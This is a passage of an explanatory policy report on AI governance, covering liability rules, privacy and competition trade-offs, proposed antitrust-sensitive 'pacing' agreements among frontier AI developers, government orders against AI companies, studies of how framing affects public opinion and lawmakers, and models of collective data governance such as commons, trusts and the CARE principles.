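Fixed rules make companies easier to hold accountable. An inspector can check whether a company filed its report within 15 days or completed its impact assessment, and the company knows beforehand what to do. But legislators can write such rules only for the dangers they foresee.

In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, Cofone argues that the law rewards companies for completing formalities while leaving the social consequences unaddressed. A company may keep the promises in its privacy policy, carry out an assessment and appoint a data protection officer, but most harm from AI depends on what the company later infers and what it does with the inference. People could not have foreseen either when they clicked "I agree". Cofone compares this with driving, where a driver who keeps to the speed limit and has working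 headlights can still be liable for hitting someone, because negligence law also requires reasonable care. Cofone wants a similar duty for uses of data and AI, in addition to the formalities.

Companies can also redesign what they do so that a rule no longer applies. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, take this idea from the law professor Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA in 2003. Wu argued that programmers could use code to reduce the burden of a law, much as other people lobby to change it. Yew and Judge find companies using technologies they present as protective both to avoid laws and to try to change them.

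One of their examples of avoidance is synthetic data, artificial records that a computer generates to resemble real ones. If the company behind the epilepsy tool trained it on synthetic patient files instead of real letters, and nobody could trace a file to a patient, the company could argue that data protection law did not cover the training. The tool would still produce guesses about real applicants' illnesses. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, raises a similar question, and some researchers think developers could also use it to avoid thresholds for computing power.

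AI companies have tried to shape regulation by pointing to the state of AI safety science. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating AI risks were "nascent" and that officials should concentrate on improving them. In 2024, responding to SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the immaturity of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge object that this argument directs attention towards voluntary tests in which the companies are the experts.

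Their argument does not depend on the technologies being useless, and they say so. End-to-end encryption protects private messages and also spares the company the cost of answering official requests to read them. A technique's convenient legal effect does not show that a company adopted it for that reason. Amodei also had a point about prescriptive rules, because o1-mini soon exposed the limits of SB 1047's computing threshold.

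Flexible duties also have problems. A pedestrian usually knows that a car hit them, but an insurance applicant may never know that a model inferred they had an illness, so often no one would bring a negligence claim. A claim also requires an injury that courts recognise. Cofone wants courts to recognise a loss of privacy even when no money is lost, which would require a larger change than the driving comparison suggests. A vague duty also lets officials punish companies they dislike. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, already complains that the US government has no thresholds for deciding whether developers have kept their commitments.

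Most of this conflict comes from how legislatures design the law. A legislature can treat its rules as a minimum and leave a general duty in place for whatever they miss, as California did when it preserved claims under other laws in SB 53. If it instead makes compliance a complete defence, companies that follow the rules escape liability for harms the rules miss. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused AI executives of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). But under a general duty, a company that has followed every rule can never be certain it is safe from a lawsuit, and small companies can least afford the lawyers.

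### Sharing data without exposing people

One way to limit a large company's power is to make it share what it has with rivals, as Google must soon do with its anonymised search data. But search data can identify the people who searched, even without their names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches.

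Anonymisation reduces the danger but makes the data less useful to competitors. Suppose Google released a query only if at least 30 people had typed it. A small search engine would learn which results people choose after typing "epilepsy symptoms", which it could probably work out for itself. It would get nothing for the long, unusual queries that it answers badly, which are also the most likely to mention a rare illness together with a town or an employer. Lowering the threshold to five would help the small search engine but expose more people.

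Privacy can also give a large company a respectable reason to keep control of its data. Yew and Judge quote Google's response to a consultation on the draft AI Act. Google wanted developers to prioritise privacy-enhancing technologies, and noted that this would make it difficult to "provide direct access to datasets", which the draft required. Google was writing about access for authorities, but a company could make the same argument against giving access to a rival.

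Privacy law may even strengthen large companies unintentionally. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used when the GDPR took effect. Within a week, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers.

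Supporters of privacy rights can answer that the regulator has no right to give the records away. Someone who accepted Google keeping their searches did not agree to ten other companies having copies, and each extra copy could be stolen. Supporters of sharing can answer that Google will have the records either way and can use them to improve its own AI.

Some measures both protect privacy and limit corporate power. If a gatekeeper needs consent before it combines data from several services, users get a choice and the company may lose part of its advantage. In 2023, in a case arising from Germany's order against Facebook, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider GDPR breaches when deciding whether a company has abused its dominance. Tucker's proposed caps on data would also reduce a company's power without giving the data to anyone else.

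Limiting a company's power unavoidably conflicts with people's privacy only when the remedy is to share detailed records about them. Regulators could often choose another remedy, and they may have good reason to for frontier AI, because computing power is scarcer than data about individuals. A public computing cluster, such as California's planned CalCompute, would help smaller developers without exposing anyone's searches.

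### Slowing down together

Safety can conflict with competition law when developers want to agree on limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published on 12 September 2026, argued that AI systems now speed up the development of their successors, that safety research can't keep up, and that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed weak safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined his call to pace frontier development the same day.

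The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes three steps in the proposal. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access, as supervisors do in large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. They might also limit training computation or the use of AI to improve AI. The last step would bring in non-democratic governments, with inspections to verify compliance.

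The second step conflicts with the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm but condemn some kinds outright, including bare agreements between competitors to restrict output. An agreement between developers to postpone stronger models is, in form, an agreement of this kind. Amodei accepted that some useful coordination would need government support, "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

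Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement. There is also little reason to expect the others to stop.
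- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If they sign a formal agreement to pause together, a court could condemn it without considering their reasons.

The features that would make a pause in AI development work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors. US antitrust law may not excuse such an agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general may sue even when federal officials approve of the agreement.

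Sacks thinks Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down whenever they like without permission, because they have a duopoly at the frontier and customers already want models that behave predictably. OpenAI did pause some training and work on its next model, Astra, after the break-in. But its flagship in November was a version of Astra, so the delay was months at most. Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, had argued earlier that a pause by one developer would mainly change who was in front, and the same would happen if two stopped and a third carried on.

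Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, objects to the arrangement itself. She compares it with the self-governance schemes Meta started around 2018, which seemed to her meant mainly to forestall scrutiny, and points to later jury trials that revealed Meta had concealed evidence of harm to children. Khan argues that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that enforcers should use these laws against companies and executives now. She says Congress should then consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

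The bank comparison has also drawn criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators Amodei has in mind come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has no power to impose fines. Anthropic says it can't veto reports by the METR staff it let in but can require narrow redactions. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions METR's independence because one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine expects the proposals to entrench the leading companies, since newcomers would struggle to pay for compliance.

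That charge fits some parts of the proposal better than others. Permanent evaluators and audits cost a small company proportionally more, so requiring them of everyone would protect the leaders. A limit that applies only at the frontier instead holds the leaders back while others catch up. The magazine quotes Amodei as saying that regulation covering all US frontier companies is "the most effective method of pacing", so the antitrust waiver was not his preferred answer. But a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers would have overridden state disclosure laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

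Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts agreements between competitors. Huijts thinks Article 101 may allow carefully structured discussions on common safety standards, provided they do not keep new companies out or stop them growing. He distinguishes safety cooperation from coordination meant to limit output or protect incumbents. The difference can be hard to see from outside. In 2021, for example, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because German carmakers had agreed, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers who agreed on a common safety standard could likewise agree to do no more than meet it.

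The legal conflict comes from how the rules are designed, and a legislature could remove most of it. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a defined danger threshold, as Felstead suggests, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. In September, 25 attorneys general asked Congress for compulsory federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation on the pace of AI. They also asked for safeguards against AI rules shielding companies from antitrust law, so they evidently thought these requests were compatible. A smaller step would be a narrow exemption, which Lawfare suggests modelling on the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It could protect developers who exchange test results while leaving agreements on release dates illegal.

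Sacks also rejects the statutory route. Fortune (2026) reported that he told critics an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, and that its long queues would handicap American companies against China. A delay required by statute would still make customers wait longer for better models, and a US law would not slow a Chinese laboratory.

### Who checks the government?

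A government with the power to stop a dangerous model can also use that power for bad reasons. The Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic in June 2026 and lifted it within three weeks, which showed how quickly officials can act and change their minds. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

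The department acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, judging Anthropic and imposing consequences. Cato objects that the government itself answers to almost nobody when it does this, because it need not publish its reasons, meet a threshold or offer an appeal. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", Cato reports. Cato also sees a threat to free speech, since a president could use such powers to punish a developer whose chatbot seemed "too woke". In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer expect companies to hold back new models when they can't tell what might provoke an order.

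The June order belongs to a wider pattern that Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) describe in *Presidential Regulation*. Presidents increasingly bypass Congress and the usual agency process by regulating the economy directly, using powers that Congress or the Constitution gives them personally. Unlike agencies, they do not have to publish draft rules and take comments, and courts defer to them more, especially on foreign affairs and national security. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that this kind of regulation is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or agency rules. Presidents of both parties have used it. Joe Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production, for his AI rules, and Donald Trump relied on trade and emergency laws for tariffs.

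Defenders of presidential action can say that the president, unlike an agency head, is elected. Meyer and Sitaraman reply that legislation involves compromise among representatives from across the country, and agencies must hear the people their rules affect, while a president chooses whom to consult. Speed is a better defence, because a notice-and-comment procedure takes months and nobody can reliably recall a model once others have copied it. Congress has also left a gap. Meyer and Sitaraman name polarisation and congressional inaction among the causes of presidential action, and Richard Murphy, reviewing their article for Jotwell, suspects that Congress's decline is the main one.

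Courts do sometimes intervene. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes earlier federal sanctions on Anthropic as retaliation for the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. A court blocked those sanctions with a preliminary injunction. Cato's claim that a company cannot turn to the courts is therefore too broad, although export control decisions are harder to challenge. The dispute also exposes a conflict of interest, because the government both regulates the models and buys them. Fable users who lost access had no comparable legal claim.

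SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, argues that Anthropic brought Commerce's order on itself when Amodei called for a power to block dangerous models. But Amodei tied that power to four specific risks and a third-party assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions, while the order had no such limits.

Some of the conflict is unavoidable, since no procedure can make a power to stop models safe no matter who holds it, and some evidence about weapons or hacking will have to stay secret. But much of the secrecy is a choice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may review models before release but wants published thresholds, time limits and accountability. Export controls on encryption are a precedent. For decades officials published the key lengths that triggered the rules, so companies could work out their duties,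 but kept their assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by announcing which capabilities lead to a review. De Mooy proposes a public screen that changes over time, though companies might still try to stay just below its thresholds.

Legislators can also limit how long an order lasts and give the developer a hearing, as the FRONTIER Act would. Officials could then act quickly but would have to justify keeping a model off the market indefinitely.

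Ramzanali and Lenhart would go further and create one expert agency for safety testing, competition and data protection. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has proposed FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers, as a model for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works because it enforces statutes under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. One agency could decide whether Google's search data is safe to share, or whether a safety standard is a cover for a cartel, without two regulators giving opposite orders. It would also give whoever controls the agency more ways to pressure a developer. The Federal Trade Commission already combines some of these roles. Cato notes that the FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and also intends to act against AI companies whose models show what it considers deceptive ideological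 bias.

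## Is there evidence that framing changes what people and lawmakers do?

Scholars who blame regulatory gaps on framing mostly argue from cases and legal doctrine. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that borrowed analogies "architected" the EU's AI Act, but they do not test whether other analogies would have produced a different law. Other researchers have tested parts of the claim that framing shapes regulation. A framing could affect the law by changing what the public thinks, what legislators pay attention to, or what they write into a statute. The evidence is strongest for public opinion and weakest for statutes.

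### Public opinion

Critics of the catastrophic-risk framing often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about either existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone.

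The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and 0.25 in June. These increases are 6 to 7% of the scale's range. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

One result did point to distraction. In May 2024, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After that adjustment, the May result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Any distraction effect is therefore probably small, at least straight after reading. The participants came from Prolific,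 a site that pays people to take part in studies, and the experiments did not test months of exposure to such news.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out most everyday harms. If the catastrophic-risk framing caused this, these results suggest that it did not do so by making the public care less about those harms.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes whom people blame for harm. American participants read seven or eight pages on language models or recommendation systems. Some read about how models "think", while others read the same content with references to "mechanisms" instead. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harm in short scenarios. They also answered questions about loss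 of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

The wording made no substantial difference to any of these views among the 815 people included in the analysis. But the views of the 97 who instead read articles warning of catastrophe changed considerably. A single reading session can evidently change opinions, but changing only the vocabulary did not. The warning articles also contained claims that the other texts lacked, so their effect may come from new information as much as from framing. The same caveat applies to Hoes and Gilardi's headlines.

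Some evidence challenges the view that metaphors are powerful in themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies includes no experiment on AI and relies partly on a 2011 study of crime. In that study, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour law-and-order measures than people who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups favoured them. Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with a control group that read no metaphor, and found no such effect.

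### Rights, justice and power compared

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to comparing the framings directly. The institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Most read a short message before answering questions, and a control group read no message. Some messages were about rights, fairness or justice. Others blamed a system rigged for big corporations, or called for individual rights over data.

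The institute also asked about policies in its survey, including whether people should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm. But it published effect sizes only for the messages it recommends, and only for people's understanding of AI. One message described AI as an echo of the interests of powerful people. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among those who read it than in the control group. A similar message that described AI as an echo of social bias, without mentioning power, raised agreement by 1.75%.

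This evidence only weakly supports the power framing. The analysts compared each message with the control group, not with the other messages. The last wave tested 14 messages on about 225 people each. With at least five outcomes, that makes at least 70 comparisons. Even if no message worked, three or four out of 70 would be expected to look significant by chance at the institute's threshold. The institute describes no correction for this. Its rights, fairness and justice messages also all complained about private profit and demanded corporate accountability, so they would be a poor test of rights against power even if all the results were public.

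The FrameWorks Institute's interviews are more useful for understanding how people already think. The researchers found that many people see AI as a consumer product that some can afford and others cannot, which is an everyday version of the commodity framing. People also tend to regard AI as objective, so they blame harm on whoever misused it and not on the company that made it. Interviewees more readily suggested remedies such as regulating the industry after reading messages about power. But the interviews had no control group, and the messages themselves called for holding corporations accountable.

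Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have failed to mobilise people, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. However, several of the 2025 paper's authors work for organisations with an interest in finding messages that mobilise people.

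### Lawmakers' attention

Legislators cannot follow every issue, so framing might matter by getting AI onto their agenda. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. The emails contained a story (such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error), expert information, or only background on the think tank that sent them. Each version also framed AI as a matter of either economic and technological competition or ethics.

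Schiff and Schiff (2024) counted link clicks and webinar sign-ups to measure how legislators' offices responded to emails about AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Compared with the background emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Legislators in both parties engaged with AI as an ethical issue, but there was no measurable difference in engagement between the ethical and competition framings. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, and offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded most, so the effect may be smaller now that the subject is familiar.

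Clicks are also weak evidence of how lawmakers will vote. *Limits of Lobbying*, which is not about AI, reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists' expert information did not change legislators' positions, but the same information did when it came from a legislative staffer. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

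*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) studied which framings passed from the public to members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. It used keyword lists to identify tweets about innovation, ethics and international competition in a dataset that included 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. The table shows how much more Congress tweeted in weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation above normal. The last column gives the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed.

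| Subject of tweets | Extra tweets by Congress per week | Increase over the usual number | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress seems to have followed the public on AI in general and on innovation, but not clearly on ethics. The ethics result does not rule out a link, because Congress sent only 413 tweets on the subject in three years. Schiff also warns that the figures do not prove cause, since a news event could prompt both groups to tweet at once, and people who tweet about #AI are not typical voters.

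The share of Congress's AI tweets that used an ethical framing rose from almost zero to about half over the period, while the public's share grew only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Legislators therefore probably took up this framing from someone other than the Twitter public, such as experts, journalists or campaigners.

### The text of laws

*Looking through a policy window*, a study of the US federal agenda, finds that advocates of AI ethics had remarkable success in getting the subject discussed. They had only partial success in changing policy, because the government added ethical aims to an approach that remained mainly economic and strategic.

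The states wrote more of this language into bills. Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 passed, and found provisions on fairness, discrimination or privacy in many that were mainly about something else. Counts like this show which words legislators used, but not why they chose them or whether anyone can enforce the provisions.

Political conditions explain part of the pattern. Parinandi and colleagues compared the states' AI laws, and in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, Parinandi explains that party alignment and the capacity of state institutions shape whether a state adopts laws to protect consumers or to promote economic development. Choosing between those aims resembles choosing a frame, but the choice depends on who holds office.

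A larger mapping project at MIT classifies AI governance documents by the stage of development they address. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that the documents focus disproportionately on the late stages of deployment, operation and monitoring. They take this as support for their view that inherited analogies lead lawmakers to act too late. A simpler explanation is that legislators can see a system in use and hear from people it has harmed, while training takes place inside companies. Classifying documents cannot show which explanation is right. SB 53 does not fit the pattern well, because it applies to a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

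The Institute for Law & AI's review describes older cases in which a metaphor accompanied a policy. The US military spoke of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command and a larger military role in cybersecurity. But the armed forces also stood to gain authority from these changes, and might have pursued them without the metaphor. The review also describes how campaigners helped to get blinding lasers and landmines banned by stressing the horrific injuries they caused, though similar appeals have achieved less against "killer robots".

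### Do framings cause the gaps or reflect interests?

People with something at stake choose many of the framings that reach lawmakers. Leach (2026) analysed the Senate's 2023–24 hearings on AI oversight, where the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They used stories about AI's past and future to argue for particular rules, and dismissed alternatives as infeasible or even anti-American. Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* examined 300,000 words of discussion in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found that industry speakers used the dominant metaphors, such as a race or a journey, more deliberately than campaigners did. Both studies show who uses a framing, but neither can show that it changed a vote.

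Both explanations can be true. If companies promote the product framing because product law suits them, the resulting gaps reflect their interests, but the framing may still be how they got the law they wanted. To separate the effects of framing and interests, researchers would need cases where only one of them changed.

Nearly the reverse happened in California. After the veto of SB 1047, legislators kept its catastrophic-risk framing in SB 53 but cut developers' duties, and much the same happened in New York. This suggests that framing has more influence than bargaining on which harms a law covers, but less on how strictly the law treats them. The evidence is thin because New York copied much of California's text, and legislators may have kept the list of harms short to get any bill passed.

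Evidence from the EU points both ways. The new Product Liability Directive does not cover compensation for discrimination, but politics explains this gap better than the product framing does. Policymakers had seen the harm, since the abandoned AI Liability Directive would have helped with such claims. The AI Act's history fits the framing explanation better, because the right to an explanation came from the European Parliament and not from the early drafts, which treated AI as a product. Even here, though, the framing changed when a different institution, under different pressures, took over the text.

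Party politics may make the effects of framing harder to measure. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, under 2% of the national total, and on case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Its premise is that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan but may not stay that way. If a legislator's party comes to predict how they describe AI, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of the description from the effect of the party.

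The effect of a legal category is easiest to see in court. Megan Garcia's product liability claims would probably have failed if Judge Conway had treated Character.AI's app only as a service. It is less clear whether lawyers' analogies affect which category a judge chooses. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same facts with different analogies and comparing their rulings. They could also ask three groups of legislative drafters to write a rule for the epilepsy tool, describing it to one group as a product, to another as a threat to rights and to the third as a source of power, and then check which harms each rule left out.

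## What other ways of governing data have been proposed?

Most data law leaves decisions to individuals and companies. For example, an author licenses a book, a patient objects to the use of a medical record, or a company concludes that it may use data without asking. But one person's choice affects others, so some scholars and campaigners want groups to decide together. Others care less about who decides and want the law to open data to more users.

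### Public control of data

Viljoen proposes that the law treat data as a "democratic medium". She means that people affect one another through data about them and should therefore govern it together. She explains the idea by comparing two imaginary organisations that collect the same data.

Watercorp, a company, records every time a household in a town fills a kettle, waters its herbs or brushes its teeth. It can use the records to help people save water, but it can also charge more at busy times, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the town's public water authority, collects identical records to share out water fairly as a drought worsens.

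A law based on consent or payment treats Waterorg and Watercorp alike. Viljoen distinguishes them by who can influence the purpose of the data collection. Residents have a say in Waterorg's aims through local democracy, and constitutional limits protect individuals against some uses of the records. Watercorp's customers can at best leave or get paid. Viljoen concludes that Waterorg may collect data even from households that object, as long as its decisions give proper recognition to everyone's interests.

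One objector, Cate, expects to get less water under the authority's plan. Opting out would not help her, because Waterorg can estimate her consumption from that of same-sized households in her neighbourhood. She therefore needs a say over the whole collection of data, including whether the police may ever see the records.

Viljoen does not prescribe a procedure, and she leaves open whether a town, a region or a country should decide. But governments already do some of this. Tax authorities and statistics agencies collect compulsory information under strict confidentiality rules, and Barcelona has set up a trust to manage city data as a commons. Viljoen suggests that a statute could also require companies to open their datasets to national statisticians, with safeguards. Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed that technology companies keep exclusive control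 of their data for a set number of years, like a drug company with a patent. A public trust or agency would then govern the data.

European law would have to change less for Waterorg than for Watercorp. The GDPR already lets a public authority process personal data for a task in the public interest without people's consent, although they can object. To control Watercorp in the way Viljoen wants, lawmakers would have to give residents, or a public body acting for them, a say in what a private company uses the data for.

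The EU is moving the other way. Its Data Act lets public bodies with an "exceptional need" demand data from companies. A May compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would limit this power to public emergencies. An authority planning for a future drought probably could not then use it to get district-level consumption figures from a private water company.

The obvious danger of governing data democratically is that a majority could harm a minority. Most voters will never be mistaken for gang members, so they might approve the tattoo database that led the police to Ben. Undocumented immigrants, whose phone location data US authorities have bought, cannot vote. Viljoen answers that democracy means people relating as equals, with special concern for some minorities, and not just counting votes. A majority that used data to dominate a minority would fail this test.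 But someone, probably a court, would have to decide when that had happened, and domination is harder to prove than a missing consent form. A new government could also change what Waterorg does with records it already holds.

### Data and models as a commons

Communities can run a commons without the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, found fisheries, irrigation systems and alpine pastures that communities had managed for generations under rules they made themselves. She identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people will ruin any shared pasture, because each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Ostrom showed that he had described land with no rules.

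*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to the data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy behind AI. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but the labour available to check, document and host it is limited, so a community needs rules about who does that work.

One of Garrido-Merchán's examples is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. More than 1,000 researchers from many countries built it on a French public supercomputer in a project called BigScience and released it in 2022. The table shows the principles on which Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM strong, and how many of ten types of AI commons are strong on each.

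| Principle | Question for an AI project | BLOOM | Types rated strong (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Who belongs, and what do they share? | Strong | 5 |
| Matching use and contribution | Do people who use it help to maintain it? | | 4 |
| Collective choice | Can the people affected change the rules? | Strong | 6 |
| Monitoring | Does anyone check the data, the model and the energy use? | Strong | 4 |
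| Graduated sanctions | Do penalties grow with the seriousness of the breach? | | 0 |
| Conflict resolution | Is there a quick and cheap way to settle disputes? | | 1 |
| Right to organise | Does the law recognise the community's own rules? | | 4 |
| Nested organisation | Do small groups work within larger ones? | | 4 |

The ratings are one scholar's judgement of the published evidence, but the zero for sanctions points to a real weakness. BLOOM's licence prohibits various harmful uses, including fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, a ban that might cover the insurer's epilepsy tool. But anyone can download the model, and if an insurer ignored the licence, BigScience could do little except sue.

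BLOOM also shows how hard it is to say who the community is. The researchers who made its rules had volunteered for the project, but most of the people whose writing trained the model had not. Ostrom's fishermen made the rules they lived under. If BLOOM had been trained on the forum posts about epilepsy, the woman who wrote them would have contributed to the commons without becoming a member of it.

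Creating a data commons needs little new law, since foundations and open licences already exist. It is legally harder to stop free-riding, where a company trains a private model on shared data and gives nothing back. Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' speech recordings in many languages, cannot prevent this because it puts the recordings in the public domain. Some licences require users to share what they build, but these usually rely on copyright. If American courts follow Judge Alsup and treat training as fair use, developers will not need a licence and can ignore its conditions. Legislators would then have to make such conditions binding on training itself.

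Computing power is a bigger limit for frontier models. BLOOM took about 4 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 4% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 0.4% of the American threshold for a frontier model. Public computing programmes could narrow the gap, but as Garrido-Merchán points out, officials usually decide who may use the machines, so the users still do not govern them.

### Indigenous data and the CARE principles

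Indigenous peoples have a clearer answer to who belongs, because many have their own governments and membership rules. Indigenous scholars and their colleagues published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2020. These complement the older FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR does not cover who should decide about the data. Under CARE, a people governs data about itself, including data that identifies no individual.

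A dispute in Arizona shows why individual consent was not enough. Members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood samples in the 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, including migration theories that contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. Arizona State University paid $700,000 in 2010 to settle the case. Removing names would not have prevented this harm, because the findings were about the whole tribe.

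Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has applied similar ideas to AI. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori from some 2,500 people in ten days and used the recordings to train its own speech recognition system. It did not put them in the public domain, and anyone who wants to use the data must respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people. In Canada, the First Nations Information Governance Centre promotes comparable principles of ownership, control, access and possession.

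These arrangements mostly rest on contracts, research ethics rules and agreements with public bodies. To give a people an enforceable claim against a company that has signed no such agreement, lawmakers would have to recognise rights that belong to the group. Data protection law covers identifiable individuals, and copyright protects authors for a limited time, so neither fits a traditional story with no known author.

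Group rights can also conflict with a member's wishes, for example if a member wants to share a recording that the group wants to restrict. The group's representatives may not speak for all its members. People with epilepsy would have a more basic problem, because they have no council, membership rules or agreed way to choose a representative.

### Trusts, cooperatives and other intermediaries

Patients could join an organisation that represents them. In a data trust, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Born in Scotland Data Trust*, people pool their legal rights over data, and trustees make decisions for them. Unlike an ordinary company, a trustee has a legal duty to act in the members' interests. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its rules. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) also covers data unions, which bargain over money, and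 decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote through software. In the latter, voting power often depends on how many digital tokens a member holds, so a wealthy buyer can take control.

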